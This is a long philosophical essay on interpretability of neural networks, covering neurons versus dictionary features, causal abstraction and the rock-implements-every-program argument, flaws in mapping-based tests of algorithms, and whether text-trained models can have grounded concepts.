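*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. From a description, another model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than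 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is stronger evidence, because a vague or accidental description would be unlikely to make that possible.

The model may be unusually sparse. When inneratom-ai allowed other models the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, the Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5 to 37.9 per cent of their neurons. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have several meanings.

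Whether a neuron seems to represent one concept or several can depend on whether we describe it by what activates it or by its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two have almost nothing in common except a name. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of an Anthropic programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

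They also looked at how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This only partly meets the 1990 demand for separable units, because the same concepts can also be involved in other facts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at neurons for safety work and finds that they could steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

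Neurons and dictionary entries are often the same thing. In the 13 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, entries that matched a single neuron typically accounted for about half or more of all activity in later layers. In one model, they also accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' success at predicting how a block of neurons responds to small changes in its input. But dictionaries do better than neurons on the two-word phrases, so there are still concepts that no single neuron tracks well.

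### From many lists to no features

Researchers can therefore describe one network by its neurons, by the directions that probes find or by the entries in a dictionary, and each description helps them to predict or change what the network does. A critic might argue from this that features are not real:

1. If a network had features, exactly one list of them would be correct.
2. No list is the only correct one.
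3. Therefore the network has no features.

Disagreement between dictionaries is not enough to establish premise 2. The artificial test had a correct list of 3,200 directions, and three of the four designs missed most of it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists have to posit and discover. They hold that a network has a single underlying explanation. If they are right, feature splitting just means we need better methods.

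Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists divide an animal into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, without assuming that only one of these divisions is right. If networks are like animals in this respect, a large dictionary of features and a small one can both be right, just as a detailed map and a simple one can.

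But premise 1 is doubtful even if Williams and colleagues are right about premise 2. The international climbing federation lists 82 summits above 4,000 metres in the Alps. A stricter rule about how far a summit must rise above the adjacent ridge would shorten the list. Nothing in nature makes one rule correct, but it doesn't follow that the Alps have no mountains.

The critic could reply that features are more like constellations. Greek and Chinese astronomers grouped the same stars differently, and we don't consider the groups real objects. The main stars of Orion are at very different distances from us and form a figure only when seen from near the Earth. On this view, activations are real, as stars are, but features are only groupings that researchers impose on them.

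The small matching network shows how to tell the two cases apart. We can describe the activity of its first two neurons by h₁ and h₂, or by their sum (whether the first pair differs) and their difference (the pair's order). Each description can be computed from the other without loss, and both imply the same result for any change to the activity. The neurons better explain what the first layer computes, while the sum better explains what the next step uses. There is no single correct list of features, but the choice isn't arbitrary. Random directions could also reconstruct the activity exactly, but nobody could say briefly what each one tracked, and changing any one would usually disturb the answer.

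By this standard, large dictionaries contain both features that are in the network and groupings that exist only in our description of it. The entries that recur from one training run to the next and match neurons are in the network. Most of the other entries in a dictionary of a million may be closer to groupings of our own, although an entry that reliably picks out a phrase that no neuron isolates has a better claim to being in the network.

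Any single list might be incomplete for another reason. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* argues that a network can have several kinds of vehicle at once, just as a language has both words that refer to things and sentences that can be true or false. Some of a language model's content is in directions, and some is in the distances between the activations for different words, which attention heads compare when selecting what to take from earlier text. Even the best list of directions would leave out those relations.

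This shows that a network can lack a single complete list and still represent things, so the step from premise 2 to the conclusion fails. But it doesn't help us choose between neurons and dictionary entries. Mallory assumes from the start that networks represent, and the vehicles in this account do different jobs, whereas neurons and dictionary entries are rival ways of dividing up the same activity. Mallory also holds that a relation between activations represents something only if the network has an operation that exploits it. This restriction is useful because it would rule out many lists that fit the activity well.

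Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they ask whether a memory is in molecules, synapses or groups of neurons. Mace describes one problem in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, which is that experimenters can't change one candidate in a brain while holding the others fixed. That is much easier in an artificial network. Another problem, that the boundaries of a vehicle are unclear, applies more readily to artificial networks. If 100 neurons control subject–verb agreement and a 101st makes a slight difference, we could say we have a better estimate of the same vehicle or that we have found a different one. Mace concludes that we should be pragmatic about vehicles, but a pragmatist still needs to explain why some choices of vehicle predict so much more than others.

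Many researchers have become pragmatic in the ordinary sense. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved its main focus away from breaking models down completely into components. The reasons it gives are mostly about urgent safety work, not doubts about whether features exist. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) offers one alternative, which is to look only for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

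The critic's conclusion would be much more plausible if different methods kept finding unrelated states and changing those states had no systematic effect. Research on addition in Llama 3.1 8B clearly found the opposite. One group of researchers traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski then found matching entries in dictionaries that other people had trained on the same model. Removing these entries' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Few entries in large dictionaries have been tested as rigorously.

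## Matching a network to a higher-level algorithm

If removing a few states ruins a model's addition, those states matter to addition, but we still don't know what steps the model uses to add. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, we have to match the algorithm's intermediate steps to states inside the network. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This requires a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Under this mapping, every change to the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

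### Swapping states in the small network

One algorithm for the matching task has two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the members of the first pair differ and 0 otherwise, and D₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The output is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are unequal. We can map D₁ to the neurons h₁ and h₂ by taking D₁ to be 0 when their activations are equal and 1 otherwise, and map D₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

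On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), all four hidden neurons and y are 0. On (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If we copy those two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) and let the network finish, *a* becomes 1, *b* stays at 0 and y changes from 0 to 1. The corresponding change in the algorithm, setting D₁ to 1 and leaving D₂ at 0, also changes its output from 0 to 1. Researchers call copying values between runs in this way an interchange intervention. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose the two inputs, and the network's output matches the algorithm's for all of them, because *a* is always 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it doesn't.

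Geiger and colleagues write the general requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is its counterpart in the algorithm, and τ is the mapping. In words, we get the same result whether we change the network and translate its states afterwards or translate the change and make it in the algorithm.

This test can rule algorithms out. We could also solve the task by checking whether x₁ differs from x₃ and whether x₂ differs from x₄, then comparing the two answers. That gives the right output for all sixteen inputs, but the network doesn't work that way. Every hidden neuron is 0 for both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), but x₁ differs from x₃ only in the first, so no mapping from the hidden layer can recover whether x₁ differs from x₃.

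The test's result also depends on which inputs we try. On (2, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the algorithm predicts 0. But h₁ is 2 and h₃ is 1, so *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and y is 1. The neurons h₁ and h₂ track how far apart the two values are and which is larger, but *a* passes on only the distance. An algorithm that measures the distance within each pair and outputs the gap between the two distances matches the network on this input and the original sixteen.

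In trained networks, separate groups of neurons seldom correspond to separate variables. Geiger's group trained a network on a version of the matching task and could not find neurons that corresponded to D₁ and D₂, but after rotating the activation space they found directions that did. In the small network, we could rotate the axes for h₁ and h₂ so that one lies along their sum and the other along their difference, and then swap only the sum. Copying the sum from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) sets both h₁ and h₂ to ½, and y again becomes 1.

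Researchers usually find such directions with distributed alignment search. It learns a small set of directions such that swapping values along them in the network produces the outputs that the algorithm gives under the same swaps (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). The search therefore uses the algorithm's answers to find the mapping, which is a problem if the mapping is too flexible.

### A rock that runs every program

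Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost anything implements almost any algorithm if the mapping between them can be chosen freely. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument in detail.

Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock can be described as implementing a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it, so we can call its states during the first minute s₁, those during the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA. The same trick works for any machine with a finite number of states. Shagrir notes in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that John Searle (1992) similarly claimed that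 the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replied that this mapping covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. A system that implements the machine must go from A to B whenever it is in A, but a slightly different gust of wind might have put the rock in a state that the mapping doesn't include. The machine may also have rules for states it doesn't enter on this run, such as a rule that C leads to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

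Chalmers goes on to show that these requirements are not strict enough on their own, because any object containing a clock and a dial would still implement every finite machine that takes no input. The clock steps reliably through a series of states, which makes the machine's transitions reliable. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its other settings supply states for the runs that didn't happen.

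Chalmers's answer was to consider machines whose states have several components. According to Shagrir, Chalmers thought that the minds that brains implement are more likely to be machines of this kind, and that Putnam's proof doesn't apply to them. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A rock that implemented the matching algorithm would need one part for D₁ and another for D₂, and changing the first part while the second stayed the same would have to change the output in the right way.

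Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a more modest version of Putnam's idea, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a machine running a program. Chalmers could accept this, because a trace records only what happens on one run. The result might still trouble someone who thinks that only a system's actual states can matter to its mind. But implementing a trace is a poor standard for neural networks, because one can't distinguish the matching network from a lookup table by its answer on a single run.

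The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that, by Putnam's method, a list of consecutive integers also implements any program, because we can match the program's first step to 1, its second to 2, and so on. But this mapping only lists the steps of the computation, and whoever wrote it had to work out those steps without any help from the integers.

### Does computation depend on an observer?

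Searle drew a broader conclusion in The New York Review of Books, writing that brains are digital computers only in a trivial sense, since "just about anything at all can be described in computational terms". He wanted to know whether they are computers intrinsically, but thought nobody had given that question a clear meaning. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, he reasoned that if many kinds of physical system can run a program, then anything can be viewed as running it, so syntax, the manipulation of symbols by rules, is not intrinsic to physics.

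If Chalmers is right, silicon and Tinkertoys can both run a program that a rock can't, so the step from "many kinds" to "anything" fails. But Preston points out that Searle had another argument, which he considered more fundamental and which stricter definitions of computation don't answer. Searle argued that something is a symbol only relative to an observer. *The Abstraction Fallacy* adopted the same view in 2026.

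Searle is right that labels depend on us. Consider a gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1, and "or" if high means 0, because in the second case its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing in the gate makes one label more correct than the other. But both labels describe the same pattern of dependence between the voltages, and that pattern is there whether or not anyone labels it. Relabelling doesn't change the pattern, so it can't turn a rock into a word processor. In the matching network, swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs doesn't even change which pairs differ, since (1, 0) becomes (0, 1).

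Searle could reply that a pattern of dependence is not yet a symbol and has no meaning. He argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program, being purely formal, can't guarantee mental content. He may well be right, and causal abstraction alone doesn't refute him. For inputs of 0 and 1, for example, the matching network passes every swap test whether we call D₁ a difference or an odd sum. But his argument is about content, and it doesn't show that researchers invented the network's causal structure.

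### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

In 2025 the problem returned in a form that Chalmers's requirements do not block. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the mapping to be any reversible function of each layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

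- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them one by one, as we could all possible texts;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The proof constructs the mapping explicitly so that each coordinate of a layer encodes the entire input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than texts, so a single number can encode a whole text. Whichever coordinate we assign to D₁ therefore determines the value D₁ should have.

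Suppose we copy this coordinate from one run into another. The result combines codes from two different inputs, and no ordinary input produces that combination. The mapping has to translate it back into activations, but the network does not constrain which ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

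The network records its input and has a way to produce each output, but the algorithm comes from the mapping. The list of integers had the same problem, although this network has separate parts and responds to every allowed swap exactly as the algorithm would.

The theorem doesn't apply to the small matching network because the network's hidden layer loses information. That loss let us rule out the algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input at any layer, assuming it calculates with perfect precision. They think the theorem's other conditions are also reasonable for real language models.

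### Random networks that pass the test

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings of increasing complexity and measured how often swaps in the network produced the output the algorithm predicted. One experiment used a version of the matching task in which each of the four items was a list of four numbers. With a linear mapping, the algorithm that compares each pair separately was much harder to match to the network's third layer than to its earlier ones. With a nonlinear mapping, nearly every swap produced the predicted output in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex mapping gave the predicted output for more than 80 per cent of swaps.

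Their other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete a text with the correct name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet the researchers found nonlinear mappings with 100 per cent accuracy for randomly initialised models of every size.

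These random models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and neither do the small models that failed to learn the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that solves a task can't be an abstraction of a network that doesn't. Replacing a state with itself changes nothing, so for the algorithm to be an abstraction, the network's ordinary answer has to be right. The perfect scores must therefore come from swaps between different inputs, where the mapping can steer the network to the right name. So the experiments show that a perfect score on swaps can come almost entirely from the mapping, but not that random networks implement the algorithm, even by the loosest definition. The same worry led researchers to develop controls for probes, and checking whether the unmodified network can do the task can guard against the crudest cases here.

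Training did affect how complex the mapping had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect before the model had learned anything. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only during training. A linear mapping improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A natural interpretation is that a complex mapping can itself supply the algorithm, while a simple one works only once the network has learned something like that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation appealing but say that they can't justify it formally.

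They also trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. They could no longer find a mapping that worked for the random model, but for the trained model a nonlinear mapping was still perfect and a linear one still did fairly well. This is much better evidence that the trained model has something the random one lacks.

For the matching task, one proposed algorithm stores the first item and does all the comparing at the end. The theorem implies that a suitable mapping exists if its conditions hold, but the trained mappings stayed around 50 per cent accurate on new examples. A mapping trained on only 1,000 examples reached 99 per cent accuracy on those examples, presumably by memorising them.

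### Linear mappings

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Later neurons can easily read linear features, so there is some reason to expect networks to store what they use in this form. This restriction also blocks the construction in the theorem, which needs a very irregular function. But it may be too strict for some networks and is too loose for others.

Requiring a linear mapping is too strict for certain small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks use onion representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. Suppose such a network stores the sequence A, B, A by adding a vector of length 1 in A's direction, one of length 0.1 in B's direction, and one of length 0.01 in A's direction. The total in A's direction is then 1.01. Checking whether the third symbol is A requires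 the hundredths digit, and no weighted sum can isolate one digit of a number. A linear mapping would therefore miss a variable that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues knew of no example like this in a large pretrained language model.

The circle of weekdays that some language models contain is less of a problem, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear mapping can swap the whole plane at once. The model may not use the circle to calculate, however. *Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

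The main result of *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is that linear mappings can also be too permissive. Suppose one neuron in a layer has activity −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, but no later neuron takes input from it. Another neuron's activity is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, and it determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are". "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so the model correctly outputs "is" for both.

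A mapping can treat the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable. If we replace the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's, the activity changes from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender then appears to control the verb's number, although the gender neuron has no effect on anything. This happens because the diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that changes the output.

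The 2026 paper proves that a linear mapping of this kind exists whenever a layer has both kinds of direction and those directions separate the inputs clearly enough. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. The researchers then found the gender-to-verb connection in a real model, Pythia 1B, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

It is implausible that English works this way, so they also tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B has a state for carrying the one in addition. The model correctly gives 91 for 27 + 64, where the units add to 11. If we replace the supposed carry state in this calculation with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing needs carrying, the answer should fall to 81. With the slightly more flexible mapping, such swaps usually changed the answer as predicted.

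But this connection also seems to come from the mapping. Removing the two dimensions identified using the mapping lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model may have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't prove that it never uses those dimensions. However, the researchers could also use the direction that distinguishes carrying from not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten. If the same state can be used to change the answer by several different amounts, the amount probably comes from the mapping.

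In subject–verb agreement, a genuine case, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the mapping did not have to link two unrelated directions. A claim that a network follows an algorithm therefore requires the two to give matching outputs after activations are swapped, but matching outputs are not sufficient, even if the mapping is linear.

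### Natural states and independent content

Some philosophers would instead restrict mappings to natural properties, which would exclude states such as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". Chalmers doubted that anyone could objectively separate natural properties from the rest. Excluding every state defined with "or" would also exclude the small network's "first pair differs", which means "(1, 0) or (0, 1)", and temperature, since a given temperature covers countless arrangements of molecules. The main problem with Putnam's states is that he defined them by when they occurred, so we can't use them to predict what the rock will do at 12:08. We can make this objection without a theory of which properties are natural.

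One could also start from a theory of content and accept only mappings that respect what the states are about, in line with Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". But on many theories a state's content depends on its causal role, and Geiger and colleagues point out that identifying that role requires an algorithmic description. On these theories, we would have to know the right algorithm before we could use content to find it.

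Theories based on history avoid the circle. A random network has had no training, so its states would have no content for a mapping to match. In Pythia, training presumably never rewarded linking a subject's gender to the verb's number, which would rule out that mapping too. Both results are correct. The drawback is that a chance copy of a trained model would not implement the original's algorithm, even if every swap had the same effect in both. That may be acceptable as a claim about content, but it is an odd claim about what a machine computes.

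### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the unrestricted definition of implementation because we can learn from any mapping that satisfies it how to control the system. But they think some true claims of implementation explain little. We usually observe only a small sample of what a system does, and a good mapping should help us predict what the system will do in other situations or after further training.

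One of their examples is a circuit in which one gate checks whether the first pair matches and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. We can calculate whether the second pair matches by comparing the two gates' outputs, so we can translate reversibly between this circuit and one that checks each pair separately. But no gate in the first circuit checks the second pair. To imitate a change in the result for the first pair, we would have to hold one gate fixed and rewire the other so that it responded only to the second pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in their minimal sense, but they wouldn't explain its success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches.

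They contrast this with a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for up and down arrows, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child can tell them apart but still fails, we should conclude that the relevant state represents sameness only for some kinds of object. The small network fails in a similar way on (2, 0, 1, 0).

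Some evidence suggests that mappings can pass this test in language models. In 2025 Huang and colleagues used linear mappings to locate variables in models, then predicted how the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two others. Changing Canadian dollars to Turkish lira should make no difference to a model that compares the numbers. According to Geiger and colleagues, the variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants where other methods could fail.

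Prediction is the best of these tests, but it depends on what counts as a new case. The mappings for random language models worked on new sentences and failed only on new names. The gender mapping also worked on sentences that the researchers had kept out of its training, so more swaps of the same kind would not have shown that it was wrong. But if a subject's gender controlled the verb, the unmodified model should write "the woman are", and it doesn't. And if the model relied on the supposed carry state, removing it should have damaged addition much more. A claim about an algorithm should therefore predict what the network does without intervention and after the state is removed, as well as the results of further swaps.

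People choose which predictions they care about, and a critic might object that this brings back Searle's observer. But whether the predictions come true doesn't depend on that choice. In this respect a good mapping is like one of Dennett's real patterns.

### Errors and exceptions

Another reason not to accept whichever algorithm fits the network best is that it may reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose a trained network compares pairs of letters and handles all 676 possible pairs correctly except (O, Q) and (Q, O), which it treats as identical letters. The algorithm "check whether the letters differ" agrees with the network on 674 pairs, while "check whether the letters differ, unless they are O and Q" agrees on all 676.

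If we choose the algorithm that fits perfectly, the network never makes a mistake, because its internal state correctly indicates that the letters either match or are O and Q. We can say that the state misrepresents O and Q as the same letter only if we prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that whether a state can misrepresent seems to depend on such preferences, at least for states that get their content mainly from their causal role. If a definition of implementation always favoured the closest fit, these states could never be wrong, and so could not be representations.

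Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, a preference that could look like a convenient way to get the answer we want. First, the larger system that contains the network may tend to correct the network's answer about O and Q as an error, in which case the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards. Second, simpler algorithms may predict better in general, since there is evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn compact rules when they have to generalise.

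We could check both reasons in the letter example. If further training quickly removed the exception, and the network handled new alphabets correctly, we would have good reason to call its old answer a mistake. But if the network also confused other letters with similar outlines, such as C and G in a new typeface, the algorithm "check whether the shapes look different" would predict its behaviour better. By that standard, its state was correct for O and Q, which look alike.

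## From representing a feature to having a concept

A network can have a state that correctly indicates whether two letters look different without having any concept of a letter. Suppose a direction in a language model's activation space is active when a text mentions a dog. People often confuse the claims that the direction tracks dogs, that it represents dogs, and that the model has the concept of a dog. To track dogs, the direction only has to carry information about them, as a tree ring does about the weather. To represent dogs, it must also affect what the model does in ways appropriate to dogs, and it must be capable of being wrong. Having the concept of a dog requires more, and it is an ability of the whole model rather than a property of one direction.

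An internal state of a frog may represent flies, since it guides the tongue and can go wrong. But as far as anyone can tell, the frog can't use that state to consider whether flies are scarce this year or to conclude that a fly must have hatched from an egg.

### What a concept adds

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1982) proposed the generality constraint, which requires that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the dog is wet and that the cat is asleep must also be able to think that the dog is asleep.

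Fluent text is poor evidence that a model meets this requirement, because the model may have read the same combination in training. Millière and Buckner describe experiments that avoid this problem by using artificial data. For example, a word might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Standard transformers handle such cases almost perfectly, but they fail almost completely when the test requires sentence structures missing from training, such as more deeply nested phrases. Researchers later attributed part of this failure to accidental patterns in the test's notation, and the models did much better once those patterns were removed. So there is good evidence that models can put familiar words into familiar structures, but researchers still dispute how far models can go beyond those structures.

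Combining concepts also requires keeping track of which concepts go together. If a model's only active features were "dog", "cat", "wet" and "dry", it couldn't distinguish a wet dog and a dry cat from a dry dog and a wet cat. Millière and Buckner report a 2023 finding by Feng and Steinhardt that language models solve this problem on some tasks by adding matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute.

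A concept should also play a role in inference. Someone who has the concept of a dog can conclude from "Rex is a dog" that Rex is an animal and needs to eat. On some theories, such inferences give the concept its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a view like this for language models, pointing out that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. A well-known difficulty is that if every inference contributes to the meaning, learning one new fact about dogs changes what you mean by "dog".

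Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for steps of inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Using a transcoder with 30 million features, they traced a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

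If the model had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", replacing Texas with California in the middle step wouldn't have produced the capital of California. The researchers also found such a shortcut operating alongside the two-step path. Some of the swaps needed a stronger intervention when the replacement for Texas was not an American state. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this is evidence that the model makes some inferences of this kind, but not that it makes all the ones we would expect from someone who has the concept of a state.

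Models may also reason less consistently than one would expect from their circuits. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study that found a circuit that handles syllogisms regardless of subject, but the model's knowledge of the world can override it when the two conflict. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, so this inconsistency doesn't clearly separate models from people.

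Finally, someone who has a concept can apply it to unfamiliar cases. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that this ability comes in degrees. A child may be able to add positive numbers but not yet negative ones.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was active too in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Neither text is written as a sum,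 so the feature applies well beyond explicit addition problems.

### What a "dog" feature is about

If the texts that activate a feature most all mention dogs, researchers will probably label it "dogs". But the feature might instead stand for the word "dog", or for text about pets. To find out, we need examples on which these readings disagree:

| Text | If it stands for dogs | If it stands for the word "dog" | If it stands for text about pets |
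| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A police Alsatian chases a burglar | active | inactive | inactive |
| A man eats a hot dog | inactive | active | inactive |
| A girl feeds her goldfish | inactive | inactive | active |

Paraphrases help distinguish a feature for the concept of a dog from one for the word "dog", because they can describe a dog without naming it. Translations also help, since a feature for the English word should not respond to the French "chien". A photograph of a dog contains no words, so a feature that also responds to photographs isn't responding only to words. Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to one concept in several languages and in images.

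We can also change the feature and see what happens to the output. Suppose a model is writing a story about a dog, and we replace the dog feature with one for cats. If the dog feature stands only for the word, the model might write "cat" where it would have written "dog" but still have the animal bark and give birth to puppies. If it stands for the animal, the barking and the puppies should change too.

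These tests might leave us with a label that is only roughly right. A feature that responds to dogs, wolves and foxes but not to cats is better described as "dog-like animals" than "dogs". No set of examples would distinguish the category of dogs from one that also includes something never tested.

### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the parts of the circuit that seemed to be shared between languages, and 20 of these were active for all three prompts. The features' importance varied by language, however, and only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit diagrams for all three.

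The researchers then changed different parts of the task separately. They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

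This is close to what we would look for under the generality constraint, because the same parts can occur in new combinations. But the synonym features had to be six times as active as in the prompt they came from, and the swaps began to work only at about four times the original activity. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the circuit can do than of what it normally does.

One question about antonyms might be a special case, so the researchers also compared whole paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, then did the same for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that the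 proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The improvement was especially clear for English and Chinese, which don't share a script, so similar spelling can't explain it.

English still seems to be the model's default language. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). They also found very similar features across languages, followed by a stage specific to the output language.

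If a dog feature behaved like this, we could rule out that it stands for the English word. But it might stand for what texts about dogs have in common across languages, rather than for dogs. Anyone who thinks a system trained on text can represent only text will prefer that reading.

### Can a system trained on text represent dogs?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters would lead you only to other strings, and you would never find out what any of them refers to. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and concentrate on referential grounding, the connection between a state and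 what it is about. They don't claim that a grounded model understands anything.

Bender and Koller (2020) made the sceptical case with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and the octopus listens in on the cable until it can predict what each will send. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It might reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and seems to have no way of connecting the signal to one.

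In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their answer. A state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection or training preserved the state for that reason. They think text can supply the information. People write about dogs partly because they see them and live with them, so facts about dogs affect what people write. The connection is indirect, but so is our connection to quarks and ancient cities. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that human reference leaves traces in the relations between words, and that training can turn these into stable numerical relations inside a model.

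People often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a serious problem if a state has to track individual coconuts, but less of one if it only has to track general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms.

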